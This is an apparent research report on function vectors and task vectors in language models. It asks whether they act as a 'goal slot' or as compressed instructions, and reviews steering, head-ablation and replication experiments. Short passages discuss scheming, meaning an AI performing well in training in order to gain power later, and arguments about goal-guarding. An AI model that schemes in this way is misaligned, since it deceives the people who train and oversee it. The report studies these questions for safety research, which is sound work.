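# Function vectors and in-context task vectors: goal slot or compressed instruction?

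## What a goal slot is, and what switching a model's task would show

A function vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity while it processes worked examples of a task. When they add the vector to the model's internal state on a different prompt without examples, the model often performs the same task. Task vectors have much the same effect but use a slightly different method. Both come from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, and both bear on a debate in AI safety about what it means for an AI system to have a goal. One view is that a goal is an internal part that sets what the rest of the system works towards, and the other is that "goal" is a convenient word for a pattern in how the system behaves.

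In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, lists of words paired with their opposites, and computed one vector from its activity on those lists. They then gave the model ordinary sentences to complete, such as "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with an English word in place of x. Without the vector, GPT-J produced that word's antonym within five tokens in 2.4% of trials. With the vector added, it did so in 52.7%, although the sentence calls for a synonym. For "When I think of the word x, it usually means", the rate rose from 0.3% to 67.7%. The scores cover only words whose antonyms GPT-J could already produce after seeing ten examples, so the vector switched the model from one task it could do to another rather than teaching it anything new.

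The results fit two descriptions. The vector could have given GPT-J a new goal or, more modestly, it could work like a very short instruction, the internal counterpart of typing "give the opposite". Choosing between them requires an account of what a goal inside a network would be, and the literature that provides one mostly does not discuss these vectors.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-J, like most current language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those so far. It does this in a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, lightly adapted, the state at the last token after layer ℓ is

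h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here h(ℓ−1) is the state after the previous layer, and m(ℓ) is the output of a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Each a(ℓ,j) is the output of one of the layer's J attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all. After the top layer, a decoder turns the state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

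Suppose the prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" and the model continues with "slow". This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model performs a task shown only by examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers fixed by training. To answer correctly, the model needs two pieces of information at the last position, the word "fast" and some indication that the task is to give opposites. Attention heads carry both there from earlier in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few such heads (ten in GPT-J) over many prompts for one task. Because the words vary across these prompts but the task does not, averaging tends to remove information about particular words and keep information about the task.

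Researchers can put a vector back into a model by adding it or by overwriting what is there. Adding turns the state h into h + v, which keeps whatever the position already held, including information about the query and any competing task. Overwriting replaces h with a state recorded during another run. Later layers can then recover the query only because attention heads fetch it again from earlier positions, which overwriting leaves unchanged. Replacing an activation in this way to see whether the output changes is called activation patching. Todd and colleagues overwrite single heads to find out which ones matter, and they add the finished function vector to test it. Task vectors are inserted by overwriting.

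A successful overwrite shows that the recorded state, together with the earlier tokens, is enough to determine the task. A successful addition shows that the vector can override what was already there, as it did in about half the trials with the synonym sentence, but the result is a blend that depends on the strength of each part. Neither operation alone shows what kind of thing the vector represents.

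### Slots, engines and two views of goals

The phrase "goal slot" comes from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AIs might feign good behaviour during training. Carlsmith observed that some analyses of the problem talk as though a model has a "goal-achieving engine" cleanly separable from its "goal slot". In this picture, the engine comprises a model of the world, an ability to reason about means, and the system's other skills, while the slot holds the goal they serve. If the goal in the slot is changed, the same engine immediately starts pursuing the new one.

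Carlsmith does not endorse this as a description of real networks. He calls it "clean" goal-directedness and contrasts it with a "messy" kind, in which apparently purposeful behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations. In a messy system it is hard to separate goals from abilities or beliefs. He thinks the difference is one of degree, and he doubts that humans are at the clean end. In his example, Bob and Fred, who are equal in intelligence and stamina, apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion affects how he handles the animals however hard he tries. Bob's values and abilities partly overlap, so one could not replace his values without also affecting his abilities.

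Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote Carlsmith's passage about the slot and connect it to a more general view they call goal realism, which holds that goals are explanatorily fundamental and behaviour follows from them. They defend the opposite view, goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate. Goal reductionism holds that people may or may not find it useful to sum these up by naming a goal, and that there is no further fact about what the AI is really after.

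Research methods divide in a similar way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes a behavioural approach, in which researchers attribute intentions to a system where doing so helps predict what it does, from a mechanistic one, in which they assume that goals correspond to distinct internal states they can measure. Function vectors appear to support the mechanistic approach, because they are distinct internal states and changing them changes what the model does.

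A goal slot would not establish realism. Belrose and Pope argue that realism fails even for a system with an explicit internal objective. They imagine a hospital planner that generates several operation plans with a language model, scores each with a classifier trained to estimate the odds of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. "Minimise lawsuits" need not be a good description of what this planner does. Its choices depend on which plans the language model tends to propose, and with enough proposals it will probably pick an odd plan that the classifier scores too low, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without performing surgery.

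That is a fair warning against inferring a system's overall aim from one component, but the component still affects what the system does. If we replace the classifier with one that scores plans for cost and leave the language model unchanged, the planner will choose differently, and anyone who knows about the replacement can explain why. We can therefore ask of any candidate for a goal slot whether it can be exchanged, and whether its content predicts what the whole system will do in untested circumstances. The antonym experiment mainly provides evidence on the first question.

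Much of the interest in the question comes from arguments about scheming, which Carlsmith defines as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for the AI itself or for other AIs. One argument is that a very wide range of goals would motivate this plan, while only fairly specific goals would produce good performance without it, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that counting goals could make sense, if it ever does, only where goals are more basic than behaviour. Another argument is that training will stop altering a model's goal once the goal brings high reward. Carlsmith grants, in *The goal guarding hypothesis*, that this makes most sense if slot and engine are quite separable. The dispute continues. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives such counts some weight, though less the further they are from how developers actually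 train these systems.

### Retargeting a search

If an AI did have a goal slot, an engineer could in principle replace the goal in it with a better one. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed this under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". An engineer with very good interpretability tools would find the AI's internal concept for the desired target, such as what the user intends, and the internal process by which the AI searches for plans. The engineer would then rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that serve the target.

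Wentworth uses "search" to mean something broader than trying options one by one. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search*, he defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Route-finding software is a modest example, since the same program accepts any start and destination on its map.

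The proposal assumes that AIs form internal concepts close enough to human ones to express the target, and that a trained network contains a retargetable search. Wentworth says either assumption could fail. In the comments beneath the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the second. He argued that search takes a lot of computation compared with rules of thumb, and that a system that weighs ten plans, or even a million, relies mostly on how it decides which plans to consider. Changing only the standard for picking among them would therefore leave most of the old system in place. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts for recognising a winning move would be useless if the goal were to accumulate pawns instead.

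Wentworth replied that good shortcuts usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whatever the destination. Shah came to accept that a learned program could have the architecture Wentworth had in mind, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. Their disagreement is empirical, and neither had a trained network to offer as evidence.

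A capable search calls itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it first plans a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Every such call has a target that can be exchanged for another, so Wentworth wants to change only the "outermost call", the one that the others serve. This matters for function vectors because a researcher who finds an exchangeable task representation in a network may have found the input to an inner call, which the system sets and discards many times while doing something else. Such a finding would show that the network reuses its machinery for different tasks, but it would leave open what, if anything, the outermost call is for.

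### Task, instruction and objective

A task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as the one that takes "hot" to "cold" and "tall" to "short". Even a printed table could implement it. An instruction specifies a task. It can be a sentence such as "give the opposite of each word", a list of worked pairs, or perhaps an internal vector. Todd and colleagues lean towards reading function vectors as instructions. They write that a function vector triggers a procedure the model already has, rather than performing the task itself.

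An objective is a standard a system uses to compare outcomes or plans, so the system changes its means when circumstances change. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a paper on how minds represent goals, uses the example of someone who sets out to run the Boston marathon. The goal steers the runner's behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. If the runner also wants to avoid injury, they still go on practice runs but lengthen them only gradually. The paper also shows why goals differ from the behaviour they produce, using one goal of reaching a large piece of cheese and another of collecting two small pieces. Averaging the paths for the two goals gives a path that can miss the cheese altogether, whereas an agent that holds both goals works out a new route that collects the small pieces on the way to the large one.

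A person's task and instructions can change while their objectives stay the same. Carlsmith notes that people can usually work out how to do an unfamiliar task once someone describes it to them. An office worker who switches from booking flights to answering complaints has a new task and a new instruction, but her objectives may be the same as before. Similarly, showing that a vector switches a model's task does not by itself show that it switches an objective, or that the model has one.

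### Four tests

The four tests below are this report's inferences from Carlsmith's and Wentworth's descriptions of a goal slot. Neither writer proposed such tests or discussed function vectors in these works.

If the slot and engine are separable, it must be possible to change the slot's content without changing the model's abilities. The model should then do the new task about as well as it does with an ordinary prompt, and lose none of its other abilities. GPT-J with the antonym vector partly passes this test, since it succeeds on somewhat over half of the words it could already handle. But passing does little to distinguish the two readings of the vector, because typing a new instruction also leaves a model's abilities unchanged.

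A goal slot should also hold the same content whether the task was specified by worked examples, a written request or a request in another language. Wentworth's engineer writes a target in terms of the AI's own concepts, and the search doesn't depend on how the target got there. If the content varies with the way the task was specified, the vector looks more like a trace of the prompt. That result would count against a single slot more than against goals in general, since a system might store one goal in several places.

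A goal must persist through a series of actions. Wentworth's outermost target stays the same while the subproblems under it change. A natural test is to intervene once and then observe many steps, preferably including an interruption. In the sentence completions described above, Todd and colleagues added the vector at the end of the prompt and again at each later token, so any persistence was partly due to these repeated additions.

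Lastly, the means should adapt to serve the content. Carlsmith contrasts brittle heuristics, which stop promoting the apparent goal when the inputs change slightly, with systems that adjust and keep promoting it. An antonym experiment can hardly test this, because a one-word answer leaves no means to choose. A maze experiment could test it. Suppose a vector makes a model walk to the exit, and an experimenter blocks the usual corridor without changing the vector. The model will take another route if the vector holds "reach the exit" and the model has an engine that pursues that goal, but it will walk into the wall if the vector holds "left, left, right".

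## How one vector taken from examples makes a model perform a task

Two research groups found these vectors independently in 2023 and posted their papers on the same day. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) copied the whole state of the residual stream at one position in the prompt to test whether everything a model takes from its examples can pass through a single vector. Todd and colleagues built their vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads, a method that also shows which parts of the network supply the information.

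### Task vectors: copying one state

Hendel and colleagues start from a standard picture of machine learning, in which a learning algorithm uses a training set to choose a function's parameters. For a linear classifier, h(x; θ) = θ · x, learning means choosing the numbers in θ, after which the classifier no longer needs the training set. A model learning in context could instead compare each query with every example in the prompt and copy the answer of the closest one. It would then need the examples themselves for every query, and a summary made in advance would not be enough.

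Write S for the examples, x for the query and T for the transformer. The hypothesis is that the model's output splits into two steps:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The learning step, A, turns the examples into a vector θ without using the query. The rule-application step, f, produces an answer from θ and the query without using the examples directly.

A transformer's design doesn't guarantee a split between learning a rule from examples and applying it. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model produces its answer at the final arrow, where every layer can read both the examples and the word "Corn". Hendel and colleagues proposed that the layers up to some middle layer L learn the rule and the layers above it apply the rule. To test this, they separated the two steps into two runs.

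In the first run, the model reads the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum" instead of "Corn". The experimenters record the residual stream at the final arrow after layer L, and this state is the task vector θ. It may contain information about "Plum", but it cannot contain any about the real query. They also tried blocking attention to the query, which gave poor results. In the second run, the model reads only "Corn →". The experimenters overwrite the state at the arrow with θ at layer L and let the remaining layers run. This prompt has no examples, and the remaining layers get the word "Corn" through attention to its position. If the model answers "Yellow", θ contained everything the model needed from the examples.

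The experimenters chose L by trying different layers on a development set, kept separate from the final test data. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, despite their different sizes and depths. The two-step picture predicts a peak somewhere in the middle. If θ is taken from too early a layer, the model has presumably not yet worked out the task, and if θ is inserted too late, too few layers remain to apply it.

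The main test used seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. The 18 tasks included finding the next letter of the alphabet, translating from French to English, forming plurals and naming capitals, and every answer was a single token. With θ in place of the examples, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they reach with ordinary in-context learning. Given only the query and the arrow, with no vector, they reached 10–20%.

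The vector also depends little on which examples or dummy query produced it. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, varying both, and vectors for the same task lay closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. In an ordinary prompt, the later layers can still see the examples and might use them directly instead of the vector. This does not seem to be the main route, because a model given a vector for one task and examples of another mostly performed the vector's task.

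Given these results, the split is a good approximation for simple tasks, but it is not exact, because the model loses some accuracy when the examples are removed. Hendel and colleagues note that harder problems, such as multi-step arithmetic, may need more than one vector, and they do not explain how the network forms or uses θ. Their method also copies the whole state at the arrow, including whatever the model has stored there about the dummy query and the prompt's layout, so it cannot separate the part that specifies the task from the rest.

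### Function vectors: adding up a few heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged GPT-J's state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average to the model's state on prompts with no examples. Doing this at layer 12 made the model produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carried the signal, since information from the examples can only reach the last token through attention heads.

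They first measured what each head normally contributes on a task. For each task t, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten examples each and averaged the output of head j in layer ℓ at the last token:

ā(ℓ,j,t) = average of a(ℓ,j) over the prompts for task t

Next, the experimenters gave the model shuffled-label prompts, which pair the same questions and answers at random, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, fast:". No consistent rule connects the pairs, so the model is less likely to complete the last one correctly. It still has some clues, because the answers are the right kind of word and the layout is unchanged.

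The last step is to repair one head at a time. The model runs on the shuffled prompt p̃, but the experimenters replace the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts. If y is the correct answer, the head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is the resulting change in the probability of y:

CIE(ℓ,j) = P(y | p̃, with a(ℓ,j) replaced by ā(ℓ,j,t)) − P(y | p̃)

Suppose GPT-J gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt ending in "fast:" (the probabilities in this example are invented). Repairing head A raises this to 0.16, an effect of 0.06. Repairing head B instead raises it to 0.11, an effect of 0.01, and repairing head C lowers it to 0.08, an effect of −0.02. On another shuffled prompt, ending in "early:", repairing head A raises the probability of "late" from 0.20 to 0.24, an effect of 0.04. Head A's average effect over the two prompts is therefore 0.05.

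In the real experiment on GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took this average over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. The most influential heads scored about 0.053, so no single head did much to restore a task. They ranked all 448 heads and kept the ten with the highest averages. For most tasks, results had begun to level off by that number, although a few kept improving with more. In larger models they kept more heads, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In symbols, the function vector for task t is:

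v(t) = sum of ā(ℓ,j,t) over the chosen heads

The same ten attention heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. One would expect this of a slot, which stays in place while its contents change, although Todd and colleagues do not discuss goals.

To use the vector, they add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prompt is just "fast:" and GPT-J gives "fast" a probability of 0.30 and "slow" 0.03. With the antonym vector added, "slow" might rise to 0.45 and "fast" fall to 0.10. This counts as a success because the test considers only the most probable next token.

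The ten heads are in several layers, but their sum is added at only one. This is reasonable because all layers share the residual stream, and earlier research found that swapping neighbouring layers has little effect. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average at its own layer. In prompts without examples, the results matched those from adding the sum at one layer for most tasks, but were worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

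The in-context vectors of Liu, Xing and Zou (2023) are a close variant. According to Todd and colleagues, these vectors also come from a model's activations on prompts that demonstrate a desired behaviour, and adding them during text generation induces similar behaviour.

### How much of the task the vector restores

The main results are averages over six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capitals, translating English into French, and forming past tenses and plurals.

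| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues scored only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten examples, as they did for the sentence completions. The 57.5% for GPT-J is therefore closer to the share of its in-context ability that the vector can restore than to its overall accuracy on the tasks. The restriction does not seem to raise the score much, since GPT-J's results were similar when they included every query.

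The vector works much better with shuffled examples (90.8%) than with none (57.5%). A shuffled prompt still shows the model the layout and the kind of answer wanted, so the vector has to supply only the rule, whereas with no examples it has to supply all three. The gap suggests that even a misleading prompt gives GPT-J something useful that the vector does not fully replace.

Todd and colleagues also added the average of GPT-J's whole state at the last token, instead of the sum of ten heads. That raised accuracy to 79.5% with shuffled examples but only to 9.5% with none. Hendel and colleagues also used the whole state, in GPT-J and other models, and kept most of the accuracy with no examples. But they overwrote the old state instead of adding to it, and searched for the best layer. Overwriting removes whatever the model was about to do at that position, such as repeating the query, which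 may explain part of the difference. It also means the two methods' success rates are not directly comparable.

Performance varies widely between tasks. In another set of measurements, using prompts with no examples, GPT-J's vector worked for 83.2% of capitals but 19.7% of past tenses. On 34 additional tasks, the average was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the largest Llama 2 model. For a few tasks, including synonyms and judging whether a film review is positive, the vector had little effect on GPT-J at any layer.

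### Why the vector seems to trigger later computation

The vector might produce these results simply by making certain output words more likely, whatever the query. Or it might shift each word's representation by a fixed amount, so that "France" plus the vector lands near "Paris". Researchers had long known that word representations allow some arithmetic of this kind. In either case, the vector itself would perform the task, and later layers would only pass the result along.

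Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector simply pushes the output towards the right words by adding it at different layers. In the largest Llama 2 model, the vector works well when added in the early and middle layers, but its effect drops sharply after layer 48 of 80 and almost disappears in the last layers. A simple push should work at least as well near the top of the network as lower down, because the residual stream carries the added vector to the decoder from any layer. The natural explanation is that later layers use the vector to compute something, such as the opposite of "fast", and can't do so if it is added after they have run.

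The layer test has some weaknesses. A vector of fixed length has less influence where the state it is added to is longer, so differences in scale could account for part of the drop. The pattern is also less clear for tasks where the answer is already in the prompt, such as picking an item from a list, because GPT-J's accuracy on them changes little from layer to layer.

A separate argument does not depend on layers at all. Suppose a fixed vector v turned every word into its antonym by addition. Then

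fast + v = slow, and slow + v = fast

If adding the same vector v turned "fast" into "slow" and "slow" into "fast", then fast + 2v = fast, so v would be zero and the two words would have the same representation. A fixed shift therefore can't produce antonyms in both directions, but a single function vector does. The same argument applies to days of the week, because adding a fixed "next day" shift seven times would have to lead back to the starting day, so v would again be zero. With a "next item" vector added, GPT-J answers "Monday" for Sunday, "January" for December and "a" for z.

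Together, these arguments give good reason to think that the vector selects a procedure that other parts of the model carry out. This fits both readings of the vector, as a goal in a slot and as a short instruction.

### Which heads carry the vector

The ten heads in GPT-J lie mostly in the early and middle layers. When the model is about to answer, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which earlier work proposed as the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Harry Potter" appears earlier in a text, the head helps the model produce "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

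In GPT-J, three of the ten heads score highly on a standard induction test that uses repeated sequences of random tokens, but several of the others do not. This matters because if function vectors came from ordinary induction heads, the supposed task representation might be little more than a by-product of copying.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and for function vectors, using Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores are related. In most models, the top heads on either score rank around the 90th to 95th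 percentile on the other.

Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of each model's attention heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average over the whole collection of tasks, which removes anything specific to the current task. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, but some induction heads also had high function-vector scores.

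They therefore repeated the experiment, disabling heads of one kind while leaving the top 2% of the other kind untouched. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, but disabling function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

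In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, however, Crosbie and Shutova report that disabling even a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B cut performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, close to the level of guessing. On language tasks, it removed most of the benefit of having examples. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such findings largely to heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. This explanation is plausible for the models they tested, but those did not include Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B. Abstract pattern tasks may also depend more on matching and copying than the tasks Yin and Steinhardt used.

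Part of the older case for induction heads rests on a different measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. This shows how much the model gains from any kind of context. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though less so as size increased. A model can therefore rely on one set of heads to use context in general and on another to pick up a task from examples.

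In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more abstract one. They also consider that these heads may continue to perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall only because they do more than induction. They favour the first explanation because disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms the model's performance.

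*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on how models solve abstract pattern problems, identifies similar heads using a different approach. These "symbolic induction heads" continue an abstract pattern instead of repeating particular tokens. Like function-vector heads, they sit in intermediate layers, attend mainly to the last item of each example and affect whether the model gets relational tasks right. The paper concludes that their outputs can be seen as function vectors, which would put function vectors somewhere between plain copying and a general representation of a task.

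### A second way to find the heads

Todd and colleagues' search is expensive. For GPT-J it takes 448 separate repairs on each of 25 shuffled prompts for 18 tasks, or about 200,000 in all. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, published a cheaper method in September 2026. They first use a large body of text to estimate what each head would write if its behaviour depended only on average patterns between types of token. For prompts that end in a colon, they then subtract this expected output from what the head actually writes, on average, when the examples demonstrate a task:

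r(ℓ,j) = average output on the task's prompts − expected output for a colon

A large r means the head is responding to something in these particular prompts. The method selects the heads with the largest r and needs only one run per prompt and no shuffled examples. The vector is then the sum of either the selected heads' average outputs, which Todd and colleagues use, or their values of r.

On GPT-J, Adler and colleagues recovered between four and seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads, and the resulting vectors worked about equally well. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the two methods shared only two or three heads out of ten, and neither set was better on every task. When the heads' average outputs were summed and the prompt contained no examples, the heads from Todd and colleagues' method gave 57% accuracy on antonyms, 91% on capitals and 0% on translation into French.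 The heads from Adler and colleagues' method gave 79%, 1% and 38%. Combining Todd and colleagues' choice of heads with the new r values raised the antonym score to 82%.

The antonym result complicates the idea of a single slot, because two sets of heads that barely overlap can each supply a vector that makes Gemma-2-2B give antonyms. The new method's heads sit in layers 6 to 9 and the older method's in layers 12 to 15, so the earlier heads may pass the information on to the later ones. Adler and colleagues do not test this or discuss goal slots, but their results show that a set of heads that can switch the task need not be the only place where the model represents it. They also show that a poor score can reflect the extraction method as much as the model. With only Todd and colleagues' original method, Gemma-2-2B would have appeared to have no usable vector for French translation.

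In GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, the vector carries even less. With the capitals vector built from r, the model output a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. It tended to output capitals that had appeared in the examples. The vector set the category of answer but did not make the model apply the rule to the country in the prompt.

### How far the effect replicates

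The original experiments covered only a few model families. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters, and task vectors on most of them. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation between English and four other languages.

For each combination of model and task, they measured how much of the model's five-example accuracy a vector could recover when the prompt contained no examples. They tried every layer and kept the best. For function vectors, they also ran a wider search, varying the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplying the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which the vector recovered more than a given share of the five-example accuracy.

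| Method | More than 50% | More than 75% | More than 90% | More than 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, wider search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are favourable because they use the best settings found for each case. About a quarter of the combinations still failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy after the wider search, and more than half failed with settings close to those of the original paper. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that both methods are too brittle to be general tools for steering models.

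Size explains some of the variation for task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors show no such pattern. For example, they were especially weak in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but worked reasonably well in OLMo 2 models. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, on average made function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' architectures, including the numbers of layers and heads and the vocabulary sizes, but found nothing that accounted for the differences.

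Their results also weaken the claim that a few heads carry the task. In GPT-J, two heads are almost enough for naming capitals. On the same task, the vector has no effect on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model until it includes 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and results keep improving up to 512. Translation out of English generally needs more heads than the other tasks do. In GPT-J a few heads matter across all the tasks, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B the important heads vary from one task to another. The use of the same small group of heads for every task is therefore partly a feature of GPT-J, the model that Todd and colleagues studied most closely.

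It is less clear how much this counts against the existence of task representations. Da Silva and colleagues measured whether particular methods can extract a vector and make it work, and a model might represent the task in a form those methods miss. The results from Gemma-2-2B show that this can happen. Yin and Steinhardt also found function vectors effective in most of their 12 models, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the exception, but their prompts contained shuffled examples, which is an easier test than a prompt with no examples. The effect is real and fairly widespread, but researchers need to check for it in each new model.

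The newest models in Da Silva and colleagues' study date from 2024. They tested no mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parts, and no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Adler and colleagues introduced their method in 2026 but tested their function vectors only on GPT-2 small, GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B. These experiments therefore do not show how well the vectors work in models from 2026, in reasoning or mixture-of-experts models, or in models much larger than 70 billion parameters. Extraction also requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can test it only on models whose developers release the weights.

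## The case that the vector fills a goal-like slot

On the slot reading, a function vector works because the network stores the current task in one place and its later layers act on whatever is stored there. The case for this reading combines experimental results with an argument about training from the goal debate. The researchers whose experiments best support the reading do not argue for a goal slot themselves.

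### Overriding the prompt

If later layers take the task from one place, replacing what is there should change the task the model performs, even though the prompt still shows the original one. Hendel and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that accept the same inputs but require different outputs. In one pair, task A is to give the next letter of the alphabet and task B is to capitalise the letter, so the correct output for "c" is "d" under task A and "C" under task B. The prompt contains examples of task A, such as "a → b".

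The experimenters first gave the model examples of task A and measured how often it performed A. They then kept those examples in the prompt but overwrote the state at the final arrow with a task vector made from examples of task B. The layers above the patch could therefore still attend to every example, which they could not do in the main test.

| Examples in the prompt (task A) | Injected vector (task B) | Accuracy on A without the vector | Accuracy on B with the vector |
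|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalise | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the vector's task in all three pairs. The last column counts only correct answers to B, so the remaining fifth or so in the first two rows could be answers to A or other mistakes. Hendel and colleagues think that patching itself causes some of the loss in accuracy and that the visible examples may add to it. Three pairs of one-token tasks are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the later layers work out the task afresh from the examples, because a prompt full of examples of A should then have led the model to perform A much more often.

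A written instruction can also override examples, so it matters how its effect compares with the vector's. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) compares them in a model that takes both images and text. Each prompt contained an image and a task, and the experimenters added a second, conflicting task. They either wrote the second task into the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) or inserted a vector taken from the model's state after it had read the same instruction. GPT-4o then judged whether the answer attempted the second task.

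| Type of conflict | Neither | System prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions about the image | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Two formats for the answer | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| Two things to invent, such as a book title or a company name | 8% | 6% | 65% |
| Two questions that need outside knowledge | 15% | 15% | 42% |

In this model, the vector changed the task more reliably than the system prompt in every comparison, but the system prompt was a weak baseline because it had almost no effect except on formatting. The vector also failed more than half the time on both kinds of question, so the original request still had plenty of influence.

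### Combining contents

An engineer who wanted to retarget a model would need to put something in the slot that no prompt had put there. Todd and colleagues tried this by adding and subtracting function vectors. Suppose the input is the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks on such lists: First-Copy, for which the answer is "Italy", First-Capital ("Rome") and Last-Copy ("France"). From these they computed a vector for a fourth task, Last-Capital, for which the answer is "Paris":

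v\*(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy)

To see why this might work, suppose that each vector is the sum of two parts, one for which item to pick and one for what to do with it. The unwanted parts then cancel:

(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

If the vectors do not divide up in this way, the leftovers will not cancel, and the result should perform poorly.

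With the composed vector and no examples, GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time. It managed 32% after reading ten worked examples of Last-Capital, and 15% with a vector extracted from such examples in the usual way. GPT-J was therefore able to do the task more reliably than it did when given examples. The composed vector also cannot be a summary of a Last-Capital prompt, because Todd and colleagues made it without one.

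They repeated the procedure for seven other tasks. The scores below cover all the test items, including those that GPT-J gets wrong with examples.

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Name the company behind a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
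| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Give the plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
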